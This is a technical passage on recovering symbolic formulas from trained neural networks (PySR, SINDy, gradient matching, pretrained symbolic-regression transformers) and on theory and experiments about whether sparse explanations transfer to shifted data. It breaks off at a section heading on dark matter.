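If a formula has five places for variables, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to fill them from three inputs. With 1,536 inputs, the size of the activation list in a small language model that Tan and colleagues studied, there are more than 8 million billion. A formula that uses more inputs must also be longer, and Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* that the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Tan and colleagues say that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs but only linearly with the number of outputs, since each output adds one search.

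Researchers therefore reduce the number of activations before they search for a formula. One way is to use an L1 penalty. They can fit a lasso to the finished network's activations and keep the ones it selects, or penalise the activations during training so that only a few stay in use. Miles Cranmer and others did the latter in 2020 when they extracted force laws from networks that modelled interacting particles. Another option is a bottleneck, a layer with so few units that the network has to pass everything through a handful of numbers. Penalising activations during training and adding a bottleneck both produce a network designed for explanation, so neither helps someone who wants to explain an existing network.

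Principal component analysis works on an existing network. It finds the directions along which the recorded activations vary most and describes each input by its position along the top few. Tan and colleagues used it to reduce 1,536 inputs to 32. But each component is a blend of all the activations, so it may have no clear meaning. The method also drops directions that hardly varied in the recorded data, so if one of them starts to vary after a distribution shift, the formula cannot reflect the change.

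### SINDy and its library of terms

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, replaces the tree search with sparse regression. Brunton and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) for systems that change over time. The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms, such as *x*, *x*², *xy* and sin *x*, and calculates each one at every recorded moment. A sparse regression then uses these terms as features to predict how fast a variable is changing:

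rate of change of *x* = *w*₁ · term₁ + *w*₂ · term₂ + …, with most of the weights at zero.

The terms with non-zero weights form the equation. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) lists the lasso and sequential thresholding among the ways to find these weights. Sequential thresholding repeatedly drops small weights and refits the rest, like Gurnee and colleagues' adaptive thresholding. With either method, SINDy has the lasso's difficulty with correlated features. For example, *x* and sin *x* are almost identical over a narrow range of *x*.

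SINDy can only find terms that are in its library. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) says the method can identify the true equations if the researcher has measured the right variables and the library can express the true function. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) adds that researchers usually choose the library using some knowledge of the system, and that polynomials are a common choice.

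A pendulum shows what can happen without that knowledge. In suitable units, its angular acceleration is −sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle from hanging straight down. If the library holds only powers of *θ*, a good fit to small swings is close to −*θ* + *θ*³/6. For angles up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees), this formula is within 0.0003 of the true value. At 3 radians, with the pendulum almost upright, the true acceleration is −0.14, but the formula gives +1.5, which has the wrong sign.

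A tree search is more flexible, because it can build sin(*x*₁*x*₂) from a sine and a product without being given that exact term. It can still only use operations that the researcher allows. Theory often suggests which operations to allow for a physical system, but there is no such theory for a group of neurons inside a language model.

Researchers can also put the library inside a network. *T-SHRED* (Yermakov, Zoro and colleagues, 2025) adds a SINDy step to each attention head of a transformer that uses a few sensors to predict physical fields, such as those of a plasma. After training, a researcher can interpret each head as a set of differential equations. But the variables in those equations are internal to the network, so someone still has to work out what they represent physically.

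### When a neuron stores a distorted quantity

So far the formula has had to reproduce a neuron's values. Wetzel points out that this can fail even when the neuron has learned a quantity with a simple formula. A network that sorts points by whether they lie inside a circle needs *x*₁² + *x*₂², the squared distance from the centre. But its cube or its exponential would do equally well, because either one still separates near points from far ones. In general, the neuron computes

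*f*(*x*) = *φ*(*g*(*x*)),

where *g* is the readable quantity and *φ* is whatever distortion training happened to produce. A formula fitted to the values of *f* has to reproduce *φ* as well, and *φ* may have no short formula.

Wetzel's solution is to match gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast it changes as each input increases on its own. By the chain rule,

∇*f* = *φ*′(*g*) ∇*g*.

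At a given input, *φ*′(*g*) is a single number, so the distortion changes the length of the gradient but leaves it on the same line. For example, suppose *g* = *x*₁*x*₂ and the neuron stores *f* = *g*³ + *g*. At the point (1, 2), the gradient of *g* is (2, 1) and the gradient of *f* is (26, 13). Dividing each by its length gives (0.89, 0.45) for both. The search can therefore look for a formula whose scaled gradients match the neuron's, without knowing *φ*. If *φ* is decreasing, the neuron's gradient points the opposite way and the search finds −*g* instead.

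Wetzel also proves the converse. If the scaled gradients of two functions agree throughout a suitable region, each function can be calculated from the other. The proof applies only to inputs within the region of the data.

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) applied this to neurons in hidden layers. In one group of experiments, they simulated a particle and gave a network two measurements of its position and speed from the same trajectory, plus one from a different trajectory. They trained the network to give similar outputs for the matching pair and a different output for the third. Energy is useful for this task because it stays constant along a trajectory, but they never gave the network any energies.

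For a particle with energy ½*v*² + ½*x*² + ¼*x*⁴, the gradient search returned *v*² + *x*² + 0.513*x*⁴. This is twice the energy, except that the last constant should be 0.5. The search recovered the expected quantity in all twelve experiments the paper lists, apart from differences in scale or sign and small errors in the constants. The experiments were clean simulations with few inputs and known answers, so they show the method can work but not how often it would work on a large network.

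The method also has practical limits. Wetzel reports that ReLU neurons cause errors in the gradients near zero, where their slope jumps, and recommends a smoother function in the hidden layers. That is easy to do in a new network but not in an existing one. The search also recovers only *g*. To predict the neuron's output, a researcher still has to fit the curve *φ*, and new inputs may give *g* values at which nobody has measured *φ*. The formula can then correctly identify what the neuron responds to but be useless as a surrogate.

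### Can people read a short formula?

According to Wetzel, a readable formula needs familiar operations, a manageable length, and a context that gives it meaning. A researcher can control the operations and the length through the search settings, but not the context. Wetzel's example is the de Broglie relation λ = *h*/*p*. A reader who doesn't know that it gives the wavelength of a particle with momentum *p* sees only one number divided by another.

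Formulas extracted from networks often lack this context. The formula 0.8*z*₃ − *z*₇² is short, but if *z*₃ and *z*₇ are principal components of a loan model's activations, an auditor can't tell how the model treats applicants without first establishing what the two components measure. This problem is smaller in physics experiments because the inputs are usually named quantities such as distance and mass.

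An unreadable formula can still be useful. Tan and colleagues argue that researchers can use a formula to analyse how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, including out-of-distribution ones. This is true of the formula itself, but researchers have to test whether the network responds in the same way.

### Formulas that agree on the fitting data and diverge elsewhere

Suppose a network has learned the kinetic energy of particles from noisy measurements. If speed *v* is a fraction of the speed of light and energy is in units of the particle's rest energy, Newton's formula is ½*v*² and the relativistic formula is 1/√(1 − *v*²) − 1.

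| Speed | Newton | Relativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 1.294 |

If all the fitting data have speeds below 0.1, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.8%, and noise of a few percent would hide the difference. If we count a square as one operation, Newton's formula has four nodes and the relativistic one has nine. The five extra nodes barely reduce the loss, so PySR's score favours Newton's formula, even though it is wrong by a factor of three at a speed of 0.9.

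Tan and colleagues treat Newton's laws as a model of good explanation for much the same reason, since adding relativistic terms would make the equations harder to interpret while barely improving accuracy. That trade is reasonable for physicists because they know at what speeds Newton's laws stop working, but a researcher who has just extracted a formula from a network doesn't know its limits. The score measures only how much a term matters on the fitting data, so choosing formulas by score will discard a term that matters little there but becomes important on other inputs.

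A researcher can generate more data from a network by running it on new inputs, which isn't possible with a fixed set of measurements. SymTorch includes a method by Fong and Motani that does this around a single input, fitting a formula to both nearby real examples and randomly generated ones. This can make the formula match the network more closely near that input, though the network may behave differently on artificial inputs than on realistic ones.

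Gradients can also distinguish formulas that have equal values on the data. One of Patel and Wetzel's experiments used matrices whose entries come in pairs of opposite sign, so that *A*₂₁ = −*A*₁₂. On such matrices, *A*₁₂*A*₂₁ and −*A*₁₂² are equal, but their gradients differ because raising *A*₂₁ alone changes only the first expression. The search returned a sum of products like *A*₁₂*A*₂₁, which stays correct for a wider class of matrices. This was possible because the network's training had also included matrices without this pattern, so the network could learn how to respond to such changes.

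### Transformers trained to predict formulas

PySR starts from scratch on every dataset. A faster approach is to train a transformer on a very large number of made-up formulas, each paired with points calculated from it, until the transformer can write a formula for new data directly. But the transformer can fail on data outside its training range, even if a correct formula would hold everywhere.

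d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, found an early case. They trained transformers to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers, such as adding 1, then 2, then 3 to get 1, 2, 4, 7. Every training sequence started from values between −10 and 10. When the researchers drew the starting values from −100 to 100, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 30.5% on whole numbers and from 60.7% to 27.9% on decimals. They counted an answer as accurate if its next ten terms were all within 1% of the true ones. A transformer trained to predict the next terms directly, with no formula, lost much less.

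Within the usual range, the formula-writing model did better than direct prediction. At a far stricter tolerance, it was accurate on 43.3% of decimal sequences, compared with 29.0% for direct prediction. A correct formula can extend a sequence indefinitely, but the transformer was good at finding one only for sequences like those in its training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggested training on a wider range or rescaling the data, and their next model, E2E, used rescaling.

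Voigt and colleagues tested whether such models had overcome the problem. They gave five models 255 points from each of 144 known formulas, mostly from physics. The models were E2E, three other pretrained transformers, and TPSR, a hybrid that uses E2E to guide a search. The points came from either inside or outside the range of each model's pretraining data. They then checked whether the model had found the exact formula, and how well its answer predicted points from a different range than the 255 it had been given. They scored these predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

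| Method | Exact formula found, inside range | Exact formula found, outside range | R² on new points, inside range | R² on new points, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| TPSR | 35% | 6% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| PySR | 45% | 40% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

PySR has no pretraining range, and its results changed little. NeSymReS was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on formulas with up to three variables, but it still dropped from 62% to 8% on the three-variable problems. Even a small shift in the inputs made NeSymReS and SymFormer, another of the transformers, miss the simple formula *y* = *x*² almost every time.

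E2E never found an exact formula, although its results look steadier. Its answers contained about 20 operations on average, against seven or eight for PySR. Voigt and colleagues took the shape of one E2E formula for a two-variable physics problem and refitted its 12 constants to the other two-variable problems in a set of 14. The average R² was 0.989, while an ordinary cubic polynomial with ten constants reached 0.996. Because one formula shape can fit many unrelated laws this well, E2E's good fits are weak evidence that it has found the right structure.

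In another example, the true law was *F* = *qE*, the force on a charge *q* in an electric field *E*. From a narrow range of data, E2E returned 1.01*qE* + 0.002*q*⁴ + 0.002*E*³. This formula gives 1.014 instead of 1 when *q* and *E* are both 1, but 740 instead of 400 when both are 20.

The transformers in this comparison date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones may do better. Voigt and colleagues trained their own model and, based on experiments with it, doubt that more or broader training data alone would solve the problem.

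PySR held up well overall outside the fitting range because the formulas it got exactly right held up perfectly. Every problem in the test had an exact formula, but PySR missed more than half of them. If we assume that each exact answer has an R² of 1, the other answers averaged only about 0.36 on points from the fitting range and 0.29 on points outside it. Part of a trained network may have no exact short formula, in which case the results for the missed problems are probably a better guide than the overall average.

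## When does theory say that a sparse explanation will carry over to new data?

A guarantee about new data needs an assumption about how the new data resemble the old, and a way to choose among the rules that fit the old data. For example, Newton's formula and the relativistic one agree on slow particles, so data on slow particles give no reason to trust either formula at high speed. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prefer rules that use few features, and assume that the new data resemble the old on the features that matter.

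### The grue puzzle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying problem in 1946. Call something "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", but the two rules disagree about emeralds in 2031. Goodman argued that we can't reject grue for being needlessly complicated, because how complicated it is depends on vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until that date and green afterwards, people who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

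Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The rule we want fits these photographs perfectly, but so does a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to fail like this, but classical learning theory can't rule it out, because its guarantees cover only new data from the same source as the training data.

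They solve this by taking a list of features as given. If the features are the type of gem and the time, "green" depends only on the type of gem and "grue" depends on both, so a preference for sparse rules picks "green". Someone still has to choose the features, such as neurons or SAE latents, so this doesn't refute Goodman.

### The transfer theorem

A rule is *k*-sparse if it depends on at most *k* of the *n* available features. Suppose the true rule is *k*-sparse, and a researcher finds a *k*-sparse rule that gets every training label right. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule has an error of at most ε on new data if two conditions hold. The number of training examples *m* must satisfy

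*m* ≥ *C* · (*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

and the features used by either the learned rule or the true rule must have the same joint distribution in the new data as in the training data. That is at most 2*k* features, and all the others can change in any way.

*C* is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the allowed rules are once the *k* features are fixed. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible pattern of yes and no, using a different rule for each pattern if needed. For linear rules with a cut-off, *d* is *k* + 1.

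The proof has four steps.

1. There are at most *n*ᵏ ways to choose *k* features. Allowing all of them raises the VC dimension from *d* to at most 4*d* + 10*k* ln *n*.
2. A classical theorem from 1989, by Blumer and others, applies to this larger set of rules. With enough examples, every rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε on more data from the same source.
3. Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses.
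4. If those features have the same joint distribution in the new data, the two rules disagree there exactly as often as they did in the training source.

The guarantee covers every consistent *k*-sparse rule at once, so the researcher can choose among them after seeing the data. But each rule is safe only on new data that match the training data on the features that rule uses, so two rules that fit the training data perfectly can be safe on different new datasets.

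The theorem concerns predictive accuracy if the "true rule" is the one that determines the correct labels, and fidelity if it is the network's own behaviour. The assumption that the true rule is sparse is harder to defend for fidelity, because a network's output probably depends on far more than a handful of its neurons.

A language model with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons has 348,160 neurons. For linear rules on 10 of them, *d* is 11 and *k* ln *n* is about 128, which add up to about 139. Most of that total comes from not knowing which 10 neurons matter, and doubling the number of neurons would add only about 7. A dense linear rule has a VC dimension of 348,161, so ignoring constants, it needs about 2,500 times as many examples for the same guarantee. With the constants from the first step of the proof, the sparse total is about 1,320 and the ratio is about 260. These figures compare only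 guarantees, and large models often do well with far fewer examples than such bounds require.

### Why the learned rule's features matter too

Aaronson and colleagues show that a learned rule can fail on new data even when the new data match the training data on the features that the true rule uses. Suppose the true rule is *x*₁, and the learned rule is *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. If *x*₂ was always 0 in training, the learned rule fits the training data but is wrong whenever *x*₂ is 1.

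| Data | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Truth | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned rule is perfect in training and wrong on every new input, even if *x*₁ is 1 exactly as often as before.

A preference for sparsity solves this case. The rule "*x*₁" fits the training data with one feature, so a researcher who tries one-feature rules first will stop before trying XOR. An L1 penalty would also drop *x*₂, because a feature that is always zero can't reduce the error. Sparsity doesn't help if *x*₂ was an exact copy of *x*₁ in training, since the choice between them is then arbitrary. Suppose each feature equaled 1 in half of the training examples and still does in half of the new ones, but the two are now independent. The rule "*x*₂" is then only 50% accurate on the new data, although each feature's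 own distribution is unchanged. This is why the theorem requires the joint distribution to match.

### When the data overlap only partly

Real datasets rarely match exactly, so Aaronson and colleagues also use a measure of partial overlap called the weight ratio. Take any set of feature values that makes up at least a share ε of the new data, and divide its share of the training data by its share of the new data. The weight ratio is the lowest value this can take:

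ρ(ε) = min *P*(*E* in training) / *P*(*E* in new data), over all *E* with *P*(*E* in new data) ≥ ε.

If the ratio for the relevant features is at least *r*, the theorem still holds, but the researcher needs about 1/*r* times as many examples. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of the new data must have been wrong on at least *r*ε of the training source, so a large enough training sample will include examples that it gets wrong. In the XOR example, suppose *x*₂ had been 1 in a random 1% of the training data. The ratio would then be 0.01, and the researcher would need about 100 times as many examples, since only one in 100 can distinguish the two rules.

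The ratio excludes sets that make up less than ε of the new data, so it can be above zero even when some of that data is completely unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of the new data is unlike anything in training and the other 90% follows the training distribution. A rule could be wrong on all of the unfamiliar data, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error of 5%, and the ratio at ε = 0.05 is zero. At ε = 0.2, the worst set consists of all the unfamiliar data plus an equal amount of familiar data. The familiar part is about 11% of the training data, so the ratio is 0.11/0.2 ≈ 0.56, and the researcher needs about 1.8 times as many examples.

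If all the new data lie outside the training range, the ratio is zero at every ε. The theorem therefore does not support using a formula at a speed of 0.9 when all the training speeds were below 0.1.

### Directions instead of single features

In the dog, music and Tuesday example, the dog concept was a direction across two neurons. To cover such cases, Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to subspace juntas. A junta, in this field, is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. A subspace junta depends on only a few weighted sums of them:

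*f*(*x*) = *g*(*Wx*),

where *W* turns the *n* features into *k* weighted sums and *g* gives the answer from those sums. The new data now have to match along the directions that the learned rule or the true rule uses, and can change freely at right angles to them.

Directions need much more data than single features, because there are infinitely many to choose from. For a broad family that includes ReLU networks of a fixed size, the bound contains a term *kn* instead of *k* log *n*. With 10 directions among 348,160 neurons, *kn* is about 3.5 million. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to *n* is unavoidable even for a single direction with a simple cut-off. They also show that some limit on *g* is necessary. If *g* is a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, choosing the direction alone is enough to fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

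This version also covers a dense linear probe, which uses just one weighted sum. The new data need to match along only two directions, the probe's and the true one. In theory, then, a dense probe can transfer as well as a sparse one, given enough data. But a shift in any neuron with a non-zero weight can change the dense probe's sum, while a probe on 10 neurons is affected only by shifts in those 10.

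### Noisy labels

So far, some sparse rule has had to fit the labels perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues also treat the case where none does. Let *a* be the lowest training error that any *k*-sparse rule can achieve, and let *b* be the lowest sum of training error and new-data error for any single *k*-sparse rule. A researcher who picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training examples then gets

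error on new data ≤ (*a* + *b*)/*r* + ε,

where *r* is again the weight ratio. The number of examples now grows with 1/(*r*²ε²), so an ε of 1% costs a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

Suppose the best training error is 5%, and the best single rule for both datasets has errors of 6% and 8%. With full overlap, the bound is 5 + 14 = 19%, plus ε. With a weight ratio of 0.5, it is 38%.

The quantity *b* accounts for changes in the rule that links features to labels. In the lookalike forest, the features overlapped perfectly with those in the home forest, but every label was reversed. Any rule's error rates in the two forests therefore add up to 100%, and the bound allows the learned rule to be wrong every time in the lookalike forest. Nobody can calculate *b* without labels for the new data.

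### An experiment from California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the connection between sparsity and transfer on ACSIncome, a task from the Folktables collection. The task is to predict from US census survey answers whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 2024 data from California and tested on Texas, keeping only people in 30 common occupations, which left 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas.

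They turned the survey answers into 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the task's usual features. They fitted logistic regressions with 17 strengths of L1 penalty, each on five random splits of the California data. The accuracies below are balanced, meaning high earners and others count equally as groups.

| Columns used (average) | Held-out California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
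| 41.8 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 101.6 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 164.0 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| 449.2 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 603.6 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 701.8 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 101 columns, though it was practically the same with 164. The densest model did worse in Texas than the one with eight columns, and its accuracy in California hardly indicated this. Still, choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy in California would have selected the model with 449 columns, which was only about half a percentage point below the peak in Texas.

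Texas accuracy fell most steeply at the end, dropping eight points while only about 100 columns entered. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using more features from the effect of weighting them more heavily. Data preparation may also have contributed. Aaronson and colleagues set categories that occurred only in California to zero in the Texas data, so any weight on them had no effect there.

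To explain the pattern, they measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states, using total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The largest distance among the selected columns rose at around 100 columns, near the point where Texas accuracy began to fall. They caution that this doesn't test their theorem. It compares columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The maximum also tends to rise as more columns are added, even if the new ones are harmless. Sparser models did transfer better than very dense ones between these two states, but the features were survey answers rather than a network's activations.

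### The lasso as protection against small disturbances

The transfer theorem holds however much the irrelevant features change, but it restricts changes in the relevant ones. A result by Xu and colleagues covers cases where every feature can change, but only slightly.

Suppose an adversary can alter each feature's values on the training examples by up to *c* on average (as a root mean square, or RMS), and always does so in the way that hurts most. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any set of weights,

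worst RMS error = RMS error on the original data + *c* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|.

Changing feature *j* shifts the prediction in proportion to *w*ⱼ, so it can add at most *c*|*w*ⱼ| to the RMS error. The adversary can reach this maximum for all features at once by changing each feature in proportion to the current errors, in the direction that increases the errors. For example, if the RMS error is 0.3, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and *c* is 0.05, the worst-case RMS error is 0.3 + 0.05 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.4.

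The weights that minimise this worst case are lasso weights. The error here isn't squared, but that only changes which λ corresponds to a given *c*. The result also gives another explanation for sparsity, which is that a feature gets no weight if the adversary could make it useless with a change of the permitted size. Xu and colleagues extend the guarantee to new data by showing that the same total, plus another *c* for changes in the labels, is the worst RMS error over a family of distributions close to the training examples.

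"Robust" here refers to the worst case over limited changes, which *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts with protection against gross corruption of the data. The formula determines how large these changes can be. If we centre the label and the features and scale each feature to a standard deviation of 1, the lasso sets every weight to zero once *c* reaches the largest correlation between any feature and the label. If the best neuron has a correlation of 0.4, the lasso can protect against a disturbance of at most 0.4 standard deviations, and at that point it predicts the same value for every input. When two identical features become independent, one of them changes by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is well beyond this limit.

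With the ordinary lasso, the adversary can change every feature by the same amount. The method therefore has no information about which features are stable, and it keeps those that remain useful after a disturbance of that size. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) interprets the equivalence to mean that the best strategy is to rely only on the most stable features, which is misleading for the ordinary lasso. A researcher who knows that one neuron is less stable could allow a larger *c* for it, which gives it a larger penalty.

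Robustness of this kind doesn't require sparsity either. If the adversary has one total budget to spread over all the features, the penalty becomes the length of the weight vector, √(Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²), which generally leaves most weights non-zero. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) notes that one might therefore see the L1 penalty as an artefact of the assumed disturbance, and that the elastic net corresponds to a mixture of feature-by-feature and global disturbances. Which penalty protects better depends on how the data will change.

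### Shifts in simple and complex features

Some shifts also do less damage than others of the same size. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) studies labels that equal *f*(*u*) + *g*(*v*) plus noise, where *f* comes from a small set of possible functions and *g* from a much larger one. The paper calls *u* the simple feature and *v* the complex one.

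The usual bound multiplies the whole training error by *R*ᵤᵥ, the largest factor by which any combination of *u* and *v* becomes more common in the new data. Simchowitz and colleagues obtained a better bound. Leaving out constants and a noise term, it is roughly

error on new data ≲ *R*ᵤᵥ(*e*_f + *e*_g²) + *R*ᵥ*e*_g,

where *e*_f and *e*_g are the errors we would expect when learning each part, and *R*ᵥ is the corresponding factor for *v* alone. Suppose *R*ᵤᵥ is 20, *R*ᵥ is 2, *e*_f is 0.001 and *e*_g is 0.1. The usual bound gives 20 × 0.101 = 2.02, and the new one gives 20 × 0.011 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The large factor now multiplies only small errors, because the learner can estimate the simple part accurately even while it is still uncertain about the complex one.

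The proof assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, that the label is such a sum, and that *R*ᵤᵥ is finite. A later version relaxes this last condition. The proof also assumes that *g* is flexible enough to correct any error in *f* that *v* can predict.

In experiments with neural networks, Simchowitz and colleagues called one feature simpler than another if a network could learn a similar task about it with less error. On the waterbird photographs, the background was simpler than the type of bird, and changing the mix of backgrounds reduced accuracy less than changing the mix of birds. These two changes are not fully comparable, because the type of bird is also the label. They found the same pattern with celebrity photographs, where baldness was simpler than big lips, and with a simulated robot arm, where the object's mass was simpler than the joints' damping.

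A sparse rule isn't necessarily simple in this sense. A cut-off on one neuron is both, but a complicated curve fitted to one neuron is only sparse. Symbolic regression, for example, can return a formula that has only two inputs but a very irregular shape.

### Applying the theorems to a real network

A researcher can check part of the overlap condition by running the network on unlabelled new inputs and comparing the selected features' joint activations with those from training. A clear difference is a warning, but a match doesn't show that the full condition holds, because the true rule may use features that the explanation left out. In the reverse of the XOR example, the truth is *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and the explanation is *x*₁. The explanation is always right while *x*₂ stays at 0 and always wrong once *x*₂ becomes 1, even if the selected feature doesn't change at all. To check the full condition,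 the researcher would already have to know the true features.

An L1 penalty also may not find the sparsest rule that fits. Suppose the label is *x*₁ + *x*₂, where the two features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The weights in this rule add up to 2. Suppose the data also has three features that each equal 0.9 times the standardised sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ plus some noise, and the three noise terms sum to zero. A weight of 0.52 on each of the three reproduces the label exactly, for a total of only 1.57, so the three-feature rule has a lower penalty than the two-feature rule. If a fit selects 50 features when the truth needs 10, the transfer theorem can still apply, but the new data must match on up to 60 features and the required sample is larger. The version for noisy labels requires the rule with the fewest training mistakes among all *k*-sparse rules, which an L1 fit doesn't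 guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues leave practical algorithms for finding the relevant directions as an open problem.

Explanations that use activations face a further difficulty, because activations are calculated from the input. If the top-left pixel turns yellow, a rule that uses only other pixels is unaffected. Inside a network, however, that pixel can affect thousands of neurons, including the ones the explanation uses. In the two-neuron example, adding music to a text about a dog lowered its score on the dog direction from 1 to 0.5. A probe with a cut-off of 0.75 would therefore miss the dog whenever music appeared, although music is irrelevant to whether a text mentions a dog.

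## Do formulas taken from physics-trained networks hold outside their training data?

Some do, and in one test a formula generalized better than the network it came from. Physics is a good field for testing this because simulations often use a known law, so researchers can check whether a formula is correct as well as whether it fits the data. A correct law also holds outside the training range, where the transfer theorem gives no guarantee.

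### A network with a place for forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, combined an L1 penalty with symbolic regression. They simulated groups of four or eight particles moving under known forces, such as gravity, springs and electric charge. They then trained a graph network, which represents particles as points joined by lines, to predict each particle's acceleration. The network has two learned parts:

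- The message function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, the message from one to the other.
- The node function takes a particle's own properties and the sum of its incoming messages, and outputs its acceleration.

In Newton's mechanics, the forces on a particle also add up, and the total determines its acceleration. Nothing in the training requires the messages to be forces, but Cranmer and colleagues give an argument for why they might be. Ignore mass, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the node function must turn message *e*₁ into force *f*₁. With two, it must turn *e*₁ + *e*₂ into *f*₁ + *f*₂. The node function φ therefore satisfies

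φ(*e*₁ + *e*₂) = φ(*e*₁) + φ(*e*₂),

which makes it linear. If a message has as many components as the force (two in a flat world, three in space), we can reverse this linear function, so each message component is a fixed mixture of the force components. If a message has 100 components, the node function can ignore most of what the message contains, and the messages need not look like forces at all.

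The L1 penalty shrinks the messages without anyone having to choose their length. Apart from a very small penalty on the network's weights, training minimises

average error in acceleration + 0.01 × average of Σ|message components|.

This penalty applies to activations rather than weights, so a message component that barely improves the predictions shrinks to almost zero for every pair of particles.

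### Which networks gave up their laws

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 message components and no penalty. The bottleneck version had only as many components as the force has. The L1 version had 100 components and the penalty above. The KL version described each component by a bell curve and penalised that curve's distance from a standard bell curve, which also discourages unnecessary components.

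For each version, they took the two or three most informative components and used R² to measure how well a mixture of the true force components could reproduce them. They also ran symbolic regression on the most important component to see whether the regression recovered the true law.

| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
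| Charges, 3D | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For springs in two dimensions, the search on the L1 network returned

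0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y* − (0.60Δ*x* + 1.37Δ*y*)/*r* − 0.0025,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the displacements between two particles and *r* is their distance. If we drop the last constant and treat 1.36 and 1.37 as equal, this is (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*). The true force of a spring with a natural length of 1 has components proportional to Δ*x*(1 − 1/*r*) and Δ*y*(1 − 1/*r*), so the message is a fixed mixture of the two.

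The bottleneck version recovered every law, but the researchers had to know the dimension of the force in advance. The L1 version worked that out by itself and failed only on charges. In three dimensions, it predicted the accelerations of charged particles more accurately than the other three versions, although its messages had almost nothing to do with the forces. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has a readable law inside it. (A separate design, in which the network outputs a single energy instead of accelerations, did yield the right formula for charges.)

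The choice of search program may matter too. The table lists the KL network's law for springs in 3D as recovered with PySR. But the paper also lists a failed attempt at the same problem with another program, Eureqa, which returned 0.57Δ*y* + 0.32Δ*z* and left out the distance.

### Why splitting the network helps the search

A direct search for a formula for each particle's acceleration would have to handle the properties of all the particles at once. Cranmer and colleagues tried this with Eureqa on six particles under a 1/*r*² force, and got a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

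The network breaks the problem into smaller ones. Suppose the answer has the form *f*(Σ*g*), with a billion candidates each for *f* and *g*. Searching for both together means considering 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned *f* and *g* separately, the researcher can record the inputs and outputs of each and search for them one at a time, considering only 2 × 10⁹ candidates in total. The message function also takes just two particles as input, however many are in the system.

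This works only if the true answer can be split into the same parts as the network. Cranmer and colleagues chose graph networks because much of physics consists of interactions between pairs of objects.

### Dark matter in crowded regions

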